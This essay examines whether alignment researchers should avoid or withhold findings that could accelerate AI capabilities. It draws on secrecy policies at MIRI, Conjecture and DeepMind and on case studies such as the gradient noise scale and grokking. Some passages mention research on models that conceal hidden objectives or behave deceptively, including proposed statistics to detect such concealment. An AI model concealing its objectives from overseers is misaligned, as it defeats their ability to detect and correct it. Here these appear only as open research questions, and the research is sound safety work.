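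Efficiency matters more away from the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold over the period they studied. Withholding an efficiency finding may therefore limit how many smaller groups can afford a given capability more than it slows the leading companies. Their data cover one main benchmark and end in early 2025, so newer training methods could change how much efficiency matters for either group.

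### How soon others would find it

Rivals sometimes catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months, some using much less training compute.

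In both cases the rivals already knew that the result was possible, and finding that out is a large part of the difficulty. Runners are said to have benefited in the same way after someone first ran a mile in under four minutes. Rivals get no such encouragement from a finding they haven't heard of, so it may stay undiscovered for longer than these examples suggest. But announcing a cheaper training method and hiding only the details could prompt rivals to search for it. Conjecture's policy addresses this risk by listing as presumptive infohazards both the code, techniques and theories that make training faster and the mere fact that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a published technique for that purpose.

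Some evidence suggests that companies can keep an advantage for longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, among the major developers in their data, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. These differences would probably be smaller if every useful method spread within weeks. However, the estimates also include the benefits of good data, skilled engineering and training on the outputs of stronger models, which a rival can know about and still be unable to copy.

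Automated research could shorten the wait. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that leading companies' gains from using AI in their own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit founded the same year, cites rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and considers automated experiments feasible now. But it says AI systems still lack the best human researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. If so, agents could quickly test a cheaper training method that someone suggested, but might take much longer to think of it themselves.

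Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested rediscovery more directly in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They used unlearning, which suppresses chosen knowledge in a trained model, to make language models forget well-known computer science algorithms, then asked the models to work them out again. The models failed on nearly half of the algorithms, even though unlearning may have left traces of them. Merely stopping an unaltered model from mentioning an algorithm's name reduced its success rate by 19 to 39 per cent, which suggests that it had relied heavily on memory.

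The algorithms that the models did recover tended to be simple. If the same is true of deep learning, others will soon find a simple trick, so withholding it achieves little, while a less obvious idea is worth withholding for longer. But an AI company's agents can also run large numbers of training experiments, and developers have made many of their gains by trial and error, so we can't conclude from reasoning tests alone that agents can't find such gains. Even a large speedup in research would reduce the value of secrecy only moderately, though. If automation doubled the rate of rediscovery, cutting the average wait from 12 months to six, keeping a finding secret for a year would still delay it by 5.2 months on average, compared with 7.6 before.

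### Policies in practice

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was working on basic concepts for thinking about alignment, and its reasons for withholding results apply better to theory than to a particular training trick.

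MIRI compared two ways its work might turn out. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that a computer's rounding errors can't exceed what the user expects. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and a result like that should reach as many people as possible. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that do. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, so it favoured long delays. It worried less about cases in which existing deep learning methods were already close to dangerous AI, because a new theory would have little time to influence them. An efficiency finding might still matter in those cases, because a developer might use it in the next training run.

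MIRI also argued that secrecy could improve research. Its researchers tended to shy away from ideas that might have dangerous uses, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a deliberate decision. They could discuss an idea with colleagues first and assess its danger before releasing it. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outside researchers on the same problems, which it considered a real drawback, but thought that outsiders had not been getting much from its unfinished ideas anyway.

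In 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. Outsiders can't tell whether its secrecy had failed, because they can't judge unreleased results. A private research programme may have prevented a dangerous discovery from spreading, or it may have found little worth hiding. For the same reason, outsiders can't check the claim that secrecy improves research, for which MIRI offered only its researchers' own reports.

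Conjecture's policy was more detailed. It classed projects as secret (known only to named individuals), private (shared with particular groups) or public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities would start as secret. Making a secret project private required the agreement of everyone on it and of Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, who served as coordinator. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

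Readers mostly praised the document but expected it to slow Conjecture down. One warned that consulting outsiders can stretch a decision that should take days into months. The same reader pointed out that if only Leahy knew all the secrets, he would have nobody to discuss the company's overall strategy with. Another asked for a progress report after six months, and noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking something.

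Conjecture wrote that nearly all ideas are "brain food", valuable only because they help other people think, and that people do better alignment research when they can ask many others about their work. It also expected secrecy to take an emotional toll, particularly on young staff who socialized mostly with colleagues, and thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to reveal secrets.

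Google DeepMind's reported restrictions resemble these policies but have a different purpose. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, says the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead.

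If rediscovery takes a year on average, a six-month embargo keeps a finding from competitors for 4.7 months. But Google can use the finding at once, so the embargo delays only its rivals, whereas an independent researcher who withholds a finding delays everyone. A commercial embargo also creates an incentive to hide information that would help safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which draws on the same newspaper report, says researchers described the company holding back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. An outsider who knew only that a paper was under embargo couldn't tell what the motive was.

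Timaeus preferred to judge each project separately. When it launched in 2023, a reader worried that interpretability research might lead to dangerous systems before anyone could control them, and asked whether Timaeus would stop publishing by default. Timaeus replied that publishing was not its default, but that its current projects did not seem to pose a significant risk. Murfet, who became its head of research, later co-wrote the paper showing that developers can make induction heads form earlier by changing the training data. A strict policy on efficiency findings might have kept that method private. Publishing it seems reasonable for a small model, but the decision would be harder if the method worked at commercial scale.

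In 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and others from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, which combines alignment theory with experiments. It plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after a review for dual use, so anyone who wants to withhold a result now has to justify doing so. Its stated reason is to collaborate with other organisations. Resolution also notes that if separate groups share ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have very few chances to build on each other's work. Over three years they would have six. An embargo as long as DeepMind's could slow a whole field to roughly that pace.

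Resolution will have many publishing decisions to make. It has a grant of $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for compute. It intends to spend heavily on AI systems that help with theory and small or medium-sized experiments. It has ruled out large training runs, which makes it less likely to produce a stronger model directly, but no less likely to find something that a company could use in one. Faster automated research will produce more results to review, and the organisation is too new for anyone to know how well this will work. It also hopes to share its automation software with other nonprofits, but isn't sure how far AI companies' security requirements for access to their best models will allow this.

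Software is probably the hardest kind of research to develop in secret. A participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted a writer known as 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to cars and to PyTorch, a popular deep learning library. Such things become good because thousands of people use them, complain and make small improvements. A library that only 30 people use will improve slowly, though someone who expects a single insight to solve interpretability may see little harm in keeping that insight private.

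1a3orn accepts that good public tools for looking inside models would probably speed up capabilities. He would still rather have AI six months further ahead, with everyone able to look inside their models easily, than not have the tools. With *k* = 4, the tools would have to add about two years of alignment progress to make up for six months of acceleration. They would have to be very good to do that, although a field that has spent years failing to understand its models might gain that much from them.

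## Can researchers tell in advance which findings will speed up AI?

Each of the four rules requires a researcher to guess whether a question, or a result nobody else has seen yet, will help people build stronger models. Some researchers doubt that anyone can make this guess for the findings that matter most.

Lucius Bushnaq thinks proper alignment would take far more understanding than anyone has. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, he wrote that, as a rough measure, researchers would probably have to be able to write a language model by hand in the programming language C, without training it, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Anyone who could do that would know a great deal about how to build language models.

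A commenter on the post argued that people's ability to align a network and their ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it. Some insights may help one purpose a bit more than the other, but the commenter doubted that anyone could identify them beforehand. Often, which purpose an insight helped more would become clear only years after publication, once the field had worked out everything it could do with it. "I think it's all one tech tree," the commenter wrote, meaning that the same discoveries lead to both goals, just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. The commenter also expected aiming a powerful system to be harder than creating one, and concluded that people who solve alignment will probably have worked out most of how to build strong AI along the way.

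If the relationship were exactly proportional, the rules would be useless for choosing between projects. Suppose every finding speeds up capabilities by *m* weeks for each week of alignment progress, so that *c* = *m* × *a*. The condition for a worthwhile project, *a* > *k* × *c*, then becomes

1 > *k* × *m*

and the size of the particular project drops out. With *k* = 4 and *m* = 0.2, every project passes. With *m* = 0.3, every project fails. The rules can help only if *m* differs between findings and researchers can see some of the difference in advance.

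Findings do seem to differ in how much they speed up AI. Inoculation prompting reduced broad misalignment in Tan and colleagues' tests without a significant effect on general capability. Other findings have so far mainly helped capabilities. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists many model improvements that came from interpretability, but knows of no comparable success in safety. For example, when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, nobody examined circuits or activations to find the cause.

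The nuclear comparison also gets weaker as research moves from basic science to applications. Reactors and bombs use the same physics, but most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and inspectors rely on that difference. The commenter was mainly talking about deep insights, so the objection is strong for a general theory of how networks learn but much weaker for inoculation prompting, a narrow technique that suppresses one trait.

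### Improving training by accident

The participant who doubted that Olah's work makes better engineers thought that researchers rarely improve SGD by accident, whether they work on interpretability, proofs about machine learning, or statistical learning theory. If this is right, a researcher can forecast fairly well whether a project will speed up AI just by considering its aim.

The participant made an exception for specific suspicions. A physicist who sees how a result could lead to a bomb has a reason to withhold it, but withholding physics in general because it might somehow help with bombs would achieve very little. The participant seems to have had in mind Leo Szilard, who in 1940 persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons. Szilard already knew how to build a reactor with graphite, so he could name the steps by which the measurements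 could lead to a bomb.

A critic replied that many of the scientists who worked on fission had not been working on weapons. The critic also mentioned the writer Gwern, who doesn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities but whom a number of deep learning researchers describe as an influence. The first participant doubted that Gwern explained even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities. The critic answered that almost no individual does, but that publishing norms could change the speed of progress by around 10 per cent. As rough shares of ten years of progress, 0.1 per cent is less than four days and 10 per cent is a year. Both participants could be right, since the first was judging one person's work and the critic was judging a norm that a whole field might follow.

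The argument from aims works better for direct gains than for ideas that others pick up, because the many people trying to improve training can read what everyone else publishes. Olsson and colleagues weren't trying to design a faster language model when they studied induction heads, but the designers of H3 drew on their work to do so.

Researchers' aims can also change. Potts advises interpretability researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysing models to improving them. One of his examples is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of analysing image classifiers to find a classifier that beat the best existing results. If more researchers follow his advice, interpretability's past record will be a poor guide to its future effects, because it comes from years when few people were trying to improve models.

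### How theory can overturn a forecast

Daniel Murfet said in his AXRP interview that experiments tend to produce insight roughly in proportion to the number a researcher runs, but that in theory, solving one problem sometimes makes sense of many separate results at once. He therefore warned that his favourable judgement of his own field's trade-off "could look extremely foolish just six months from now".

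Singular learning theory predicts that learning sometimes jumps from one kind of solution to another. A year before the interview, Murfet and his colleagues doubted that these jumps were common even in toy networks. By 2024 they had found four or five distinct stages in the training of a language model with three million weights, most of them barely visible in the loss curve, although Murfet still didn't know whether the same was true of very large models. A cautious researcher assessing the theory in 2023 would have seen mathematics with no obvious use in training, but by 2026 Murfet and George Wang had used it to change when a small model forms induction heads.

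Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested that the value of theory depends on whether alignment, capabilities, both or neither are stuck without it. Murfet thought this was a good way to put it.

| | Capabilities can advance without new theory | Capabilities are stuck without new theory |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is stuck without new theory | Work on theory | Compare how much theory would speed up each |
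| Alignment can advance without new theory | Compare how much theory would speed up each | Avoid theory |

Filan joked that in the bottom right-hand case one would want to erase linear algebra from the world. Murfet leans towards the top left. He has worked in deep areas of mathematics and with physicists, and he thinks deep learning succeeded because it was comparatively easy and large learning machines "want to work". He suspects that this success makes people too confident about alignment, which may be a different kind of problem. Filan replied that many optimists are confident for another reason. They think the key to alignment is already in the data and developers just have to find a way to use it. If they are right, the bottom row applies.

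Progress in 2025 and 2026 supports the left-hand column. Models kept improving quickly, and no publicly known breakthrough in theory was responsible. Developers relied more on reinforcement learning and used more compute. In Mertens and colleagues' analysis, compute explained most of the performance at the frontier.

This is weaker evidence that other kinds of understanding don't advance capabilities. Potts argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, if informal analysis counts. His example is how transformers keep track of word order. Early versions gave each position in a text its own fixed code. Researchers studied where this went wrong and found schemes that helped models handle far longer texts. He thinks larger models with the old codes would not have managed this. Capabilities research may therefore not need Murfet's mathematics,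 but still benefit from the more ordinary analysis that many safety researchers do.

Companies also publish little about their methods, so they could be using more theory than outsiders know. Fast progress so far doesn't rule out a later obstacle that only theory can remove. Murfet said he would reconsider if capabilities seemed stuck while the companies' practical alignment work was making real progress, because theory would then be in the worst of the four positions.

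### The gradient noise scale

Another way to judge the rules is to apply them to past findings, using only what people knew when each finding came out, and compare the verdicts with what happened. In December 2018, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, a study of how many examples a developer should use for each training step.

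A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the direction that lowers the loss, and a developer can divide the work among more chips and finish in fewer steps. Beyond a certain size, though, the estimate is already accurate enough and extra examples are mostly wasted. The researchers proposed a statistic, the gradient noise scale, to predict roughly where this happens. In its simplest form it is

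*B* = *V* / *G*²

where *G* is the length of the average gradient (the list of numbers that tells training how to change each weight) and *V* measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary around that average. If *V* is 5,000 and *G*² is 5, the noise scale is 1,000 examples.

Under some simplifying assumptions, a step with a batch of *b* examples achieves 1/(1 + *B*/*b*) of the progress that a step with a perfect estimate of the gradient would, where *B* is the noise scale. If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 100 achieves 9 per cent of that progress, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50 per cent and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91 per cent. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples therefore makes each step about 5.5 times as effective, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it only about 1.8 times as effective, although each increase takes ten times as many examples.

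The researchers tested the statistic on image recognition, language modelling and games, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch reasonably well. It generally grew during training as the loss fell, and was much larger for difficult tasks such as the video game Dota 2.

All four rules would have warned against this project on the gradient noise scale or against publishing it. The project studied loss rather than what a model aims at, an AI company paid for it, its purpose was to improve training, and its findings helped developers avoid wasting compute or time. Those warnings would have been correct, because the developers of GPT-3 reported in 2020 that they had measured the gradient noise scale during training and used it to guide their choice of batch size.

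It is much less clear that the paper made GPT-3 arrive sooner. A month before the paper appeared, Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google published a large independent study of how batch size affects training time. OpenAI could also have tried several batch sizes on smaller models and chosen one that worked. The rules predicted that a company would use the finding, but the paper may have made very little difference.

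### The study of grokking

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied what happens inside a network that groks, or starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113 (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113). They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

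They found that the trained network adds numbers by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock. Suppose a 12-hour clock shows nine o'clock and we want the time five hours later. Nine is at 270 degrees and five hours adds 150, for a total of 420. Subtracting a full turn leaves 60 degrees, the position of two o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that position, so two o'clock scores 1 and three o'clock scores about 0.87. On a clock with 113 positions, the nearest wrong answer would score about 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network therefore combines several clocks that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

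Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure it throughout training. It developed gradually, long before the model's answers to new sums improved. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. This suggests that someone with the right measurement might notice a dangerous ability before it shows up in a model's behaviour.

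The rule about alignment-specific phenomena would probably have counted against the grokking study, because how networks generalise is a central question for capabilities. The study would have passed the other rules, because nobody would pay for a model that can only do modular addition, the researchers were explaining an existing training process, and their result didn't make that process cheaper. Nanda wrote in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that he would be "pretty surprised" if his grokking work was directly useful for capabilities.

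So far he seems to have been right about direct uses, but later research on the same subject has produced a modest practical result. In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary language models also use wave-like representations to add numbers. The next year some of the same researchers built such representations into a model's input. On six-digit decimal addition, their method reached 99 per cent accuracy with 64 times less data than standard ways of representing numbers. The gain is large, but the problem is a small one because a language model can use a calculator. There is no public sign that a leading company has adopted the method.

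### The rules' record

The table adds four findings from earlier sections. A hit is a finding that the rule flagged and that developers later used, or built on, to make stronger or cheaper models. A miss is a finding that they used in this way although the rule had not flagged it. A false alarm is a flagged finding with no known significant use, and a correct pass is an unflagged finding with no known use. The categories are based on use because nobody can observe how much a finding accelerated AI.

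| Finding | Study alignment-specific phenomena | Ask if a company would pay | Prefer analysis to improving training | Withhold efficiency findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, 2017 | Miss | Unclear | Hit | Unclear | Became a routine part of training chat assistants |
| Gradient noise scale, 2018 | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit | OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 |
| Induction heads, 2022 | Hit | Miss | Unclear | Miss | Influenced H3, Hyena and Mamba |
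| Grokking mechanism, 2023 | False alarm so far | Correct pass so far | Correct pass so far | Correct pass so far | More research, but no known use in leading models |
| Attention sinks, 2023 | Hit | Hit | Miss | Hit | Led to cheaper long conversations and changes in model design |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Provided tests for inoculation prompting, which Anthropic uses in training |

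Each rule missed one of the four findings that developers clearly used, but every one of the four was flagged by at least one rule. A researcher who avoided every question that any rule flagged would have avoided all four, but would also have given up studying grokking. The rules all agreed only about the gradient noise scale, which was an obvious case because the paper was about efficient training.

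Some of the verdicts are debatable, and it is hard to set aside the known outcome when making them. Induction heads count as a hit for the first rule because Olsson and colleagues studied a general ability and measured it by loss. But in 2022 they could reasonably have replied that they were studying how dangerous abilities might emerge, which would have made the project alignment-specific and the verdict a miss. RLHF is similarly hard to classify under the pay test, because companies weren't spending much on it in 2017, but someone who thought about what customers want might have predicted that they would.

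### Why there is no error rate

This table can't show how often the rules are wrong. Most of its findings are well known because something came of them, while nobody writes the history of the hundreds of papers on training dynamics that had no visible effect.

Suppose deep learning science has produced 1,000 findings and developers have used 20 of them. A rule flags 15 of these 20, but also 300 of the 980 that nobody used. The rule catches 75 per cent of the dangerous findings, but only 15 of its 315 warnings, or about 5 per cent, are correct. The second figure matters more to a researcher who has just received a warning. It can't be calculated from the famous cases alone, because it depends on how many unused findings the rule flagged.

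Secrecy could also distort the first figure. If companies have secretly used another 40 findings that the rule let through, the rule caught only 15 of 60, or 25 per cent. OpenAI mentioned the gradient noise scale in its paper about GPT-3, but a company that used the same statistic today might never say so, and the finding would then look harmless.

In a fairer test, several people would independently apply the rules to a random sample of papers from, say, 2020, with any sign of what happened later removed. Other people would then trace how each paper was used. This would avoid relying on famous cases and show how much the verdicts agree, but it would still miss private uses.

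### A few findings with most of the impact

Even a random sample of findings could mislead, because a small number of findings probably cause most of the effect on AI progress. Hobbhahn and Chan give the original transformer paper as an example. They warn that someone who has published five minor results without causing harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too.

For example, suppose each paper from a research group has a 1 per cent chance of speeding up AI by 50 weeks and otherwise has no effect. With *k* = 4, the expected loss per paper is two weeks of alignment progress. Yet after 20 papers, the group has an 82 per cent chance of having caused no acceleration, in which case its members might reasonably feel that their judgement was good.

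A rule can look better than it is for the same reason. Imagine 99 findings that each speed up AI by one day, and one that speeds it up by 300 days. A rule that judges the 99 correctly but misses the large one is right 99 per cent of the time, yet it misses three-quarters of the total acceleration. Minor findings may also differ in kind from major ones. A group that has described 20 circuits in existing models has learned very little about what would happen if it published a general theory of superposition.

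Hobbhahn and Chan point out that the benefits are just as uneven, which makes their warning hard to apply. The finding most likely to greatly speed up AI may also be the one most likely to transform alignment research, and there is no past record from which to predict either effect.

### How well experts predict impact

Potts has seen several obscure subjects become central to AI, including neural networks. He recalls that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the most popular topic almost overnight in 2022. He adds that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption depended on it. These examples show that a confident dismissal can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often, because he doesn't count the subjects that people dismissed correctly.

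An experiment at the 2014 machine learning conference NeurIPS comes closer to measuring this. The organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same sample of submissions. Seven years later, they compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising the best ones. This is only indirect evidence about capability gains, because citations measure academic influence and the reviewers weren't trying to predict them. But if researchers judge danger in the same way, they could reliably identify projects that won't speed up AI and still miss the rare one that will.

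In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a more relevant kind of forecast by asking experts in language processing which of two research ideas with the same goal would score better on benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A language model that the researchers had trained for the task, and that could look up earlier papers, was right on 64.4 per cent of the same questions. The experts' poor score suggests that researchers will struggle to compare the risks of similar projects, even when the effect is direct and measurable within months. The rules can still be useful, because telling a study of deception from a new optimiser is much easier than choosing between two ideas with the same goal.

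## What do these rules cost the research?

Researchers who follow the rules give up some questions, and the field loses whatever the answers would have contributed to alignment. The rules may also discourage people from joining the field. The lost research is easy to overlook because studies that were never done don't appear in the literature. One way to identify it is to check which questions on published lists of open questions the rules would exclude.

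### Nineteen open questions

Simon and colleagues list ten open directions that they expect a theory of deep learning to resolve within the next decade. The table checks each direction against a strict reading of the three rules about choosing questions. A "yes" in any column counts against the direction. The last column is "yes" only where the stated goal includes changing how people train models. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

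| Open direction | Not specific to alignment? | Would a company pay? | Meant to change training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find simple, solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning | Yes | No | No |
| Develop a theory of natural data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Find out whether networks favour simple functions | Yes | No | No |
| Define formally what a learned feature is | Yes | No | No |
| Find out whether finite networks approximate infinite ones | Yes | Unclear | No |
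| Understand and eliminate hyperparameters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predict the exponents in scaling laws | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explain how the curvature of the loss affects what networks learn | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Explain what makes a good optimiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find out how far different models learn similar representations | Yes | No | No |

The rule about alignment-specific phenomena would exclude all ten items on the list, but only four clearly conflict with any of the other rules.

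An alignment funder's list does little better than the academic theorists' list, where such a result might be expected. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project and published the questions it wanted researchers to work on. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes nine questions on training dynamics.

| Question | Not specific to alignment? | Would a company pay? | Meant to change training? |
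|---|---|---|---|
| How do the weights respond to particular training data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which optimisers and architectures favour deceptive over helpful behaviour? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why do common practices, such as particular batch sizes, work? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which different solutions can training reach, and what selects them? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Which abilities must a network learn early or not at all? | Yes | Yes | No |
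| What affects the exponents in scaling laws? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a few large-scale variables predict how training will turn out? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do training dynamics differ in reinforcement learning? | Yes | Unclear | No |
| When do hidden objectives form, and can developers detect and control this? | No | No | Yes |

None of the 19 questions passes all three rules. Even the questions about deceptive behaviour and hidden objectives fail, because the point of answering them is to train models differently. Some of these judgements are debatable, and both lists are mainly about training, which makes their questions more likely to fail. Still, a researcher who avoided every question that failed a rule would have to leave this part of the field.

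Alignment funders have supported work that these rules would discourage. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thinks the safety community underrates. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict which solution a training run will reach. They hope to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. They will also test whether a change to a transformer's attention mechanism makes training faster and improves performance, and that test would count against the project under all three rules.

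UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria for judging proposals: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and whether the team can deliver. None of them mentions effects on capabilities, although each of the fund's backers could also apply its own criteria. Those backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million.

A second funder, Open Philanthropy, made a similar choice. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records that it recommended $1,557,000 for Timaeus because studying how training data and architecture determine generalisation could help alignment. These grants show that people who fund alignment think the answers matter, but they don't prove that the questions are worth their side effects.

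### A safety forecast that depends on scaling exponents

Elsewhere on its list, UK AISI asks whether researchers can define a statistic that reveals when a model is concealing an objective of its own, and whether scaling laws can forecast the model size at which this statistic will jump. This question passes all three rules because it is about deception and calls only for a measurement and a forecast. But answering it may require answering the question about scaling exponents, which two of the rules exclude.

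In a simple scaling law,

excess loss = *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

where *C* is the computation used for training, *A* is a constant and α is the exponent. Excess loss is the part of the loss that more computation can still remove. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation.

Suppose researchers find that their deception statistic jumps once a model's excess loss falls to half of what it is in their small test models. This is an invented example, and UK AISI knows of no earlier work on the question. If the scaling exponent α is 0.05, the jump will come at about a million times the computation of the test models. If α is 0.06, it will come at about 100,000 times, so a difference of 0.01 in α changes the computation at which the jump occurs by a factor of about ten.

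The researchers could measure the exponent α in their small models without explaining it. But if the developer changes something before the large run, such as the mix of training data, the scaling law can change too. The researchers would then have to repeat the small experiments with the new data or know what determines α. Repeating them often takes less work, so a theory isn't always necessary. Outside researchers may not have the new data, though, and they could also use a theory to predict which changes would make their forecast unreliable.

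The same calculation shows why a company would want the theory. If developers learned from it how to raise α from 0.05 to 0.06, they could reach the same loss with a tenth of the computation. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory can reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings, so both the forecast and the saving are hypothetical for now.

### How much would be lost with the theory?

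Simon and colleagues give two safety reasons for wanting a theory. Governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and mechanistic interpretability depends on assumptions that nobody has properly justified. One such assumption is that each concept in a network corresponds to a direction in its activations. A theory might show when this is false, and so when a deception detector that relies on it will fail.

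Lawrence Chan, Hobbhahn's co-author on the 2023 post about publishing, was not convinced when he reviewed the paper in 2026. He thought it made a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. Most of the research so far has explained facts already known from experiments. He also pointed out that the proposed theory isn't meant to identify which algorithms a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model.

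The main exception Chan allowed was a method for setting hyperparameters. Normally the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so the best value for a small model is too high for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues analysed what happens as width approaches infinity and found a way to scale the settings so that the best learning rate stays almost the same. A developer can then tune a small model and use the result in a large one. But Chan thought people could have found such methods by experiment or with toy models, and engineers had told him that academic theory of this kind hadn't helped them with large language models.

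If Chan is right, alignment research would lose little by avoiding this theory. Avoiding it would also prevent little harm, since the theory's best practical result is an efficiency finding that developers could have reached without it. A commenter on his review thought that sophisticated theory's failure to explain leading models was a reason to study the structure of data instead. Chan asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to do better. He still liked the paper and recommended that anyone serious about mechanistic interpretability at least skim it.

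The rule about alignment-specific phenomena would have excluded work on toy models of superposition as well as this kind of theory, because superposition isn't specific to alignment either. Chan considers those toy models arguably more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses interpretability techniques that came from them.

### Worry among beginners

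In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Nanda says that what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it, especially while the field is small and growing fast, because early researchers shape what later ones admire. He judges work by how much it teaches him about models, and would be "pretty sad" if interpretability became a field where people gained status by making models better.

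If he is right, rules about choosing questions can do more good than rules about publishing, but their mistakes also do more harm, because a researcher can release a withheld paper a year later but can't release results from a study that nobody did.

Nanda's remedy is to change what the field rewards, which doesn't put any topic off limits. Simon and colleagues give newcomers similar advice for scientific reasons. They say researchers feel pressure to add an engineering benefit to theoretical papers, and that doing so usually weakens the science without affecting practice. A researcher who takes this advice can study optimisers without trying to build a better one, but the advice doesn't stop readers from using the work to build one.

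Nanda finds it paralysing to track indirect effects. He also wants a large field that includes academics who are excited about stronger AI, so he considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. Another contributor to the post, who gave only the name Richard, was sceptical of applying new moral rules to such complex decisions.

Beginners seem to worry most about advancing capabilities, although they have the least reason to. Nanda often meets newcomers without mentors who are very stressed about it. He tells them that their first project probably won't produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough, and that they should concentrate on learning and finding out whether they enjoy the work. Hobbhahn and Chan give similar advice, and suggest that anyone who still sees a real danger should ask someone more senior. This is sensible, but the senior researchers they consulted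 disagreed widely, so the answer may depend on whom the beginner asks.

A beginner who follows the rules may also choose a worse first project. Small studies of training dynamics are good practice because they need little compute and are quick to check. Deception could be a harder place to start, because experienced researchers still find it hard to measure.

### Recruits from capabilities research

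Researchers who follow the rules judge each project by itself, but the effect of recruiting someone depends on what that person would otherwise have done. So the academic with students at Melbourne wanted to recruit his colleagues even if they chose dual-use topics. Some of them were already producing many papers for the big machine learning conferences, which he thought safety researchers might call capabilities work. He expected them to take up interpretability because it was interesting or likely to bring status, but thought even that would be an improvement.

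A project that the rules would rightly reject could still be better than the work it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a professor's group now speeds up AI capabilities by one day a year and contributes nothing to alignment. If it switched to a dual-use topic, it would speed up capabilities by half a day a year and alignment by one day. If a day of capabilities acceleration again cancels out four days of alignment progress (*k* = 4), the new work has a net effect of 1 − (4 × 0.5) = −1 day a year. The old work had a net effect of −4 days, so the switch gains the equivalent of three days of alignment progress a year.

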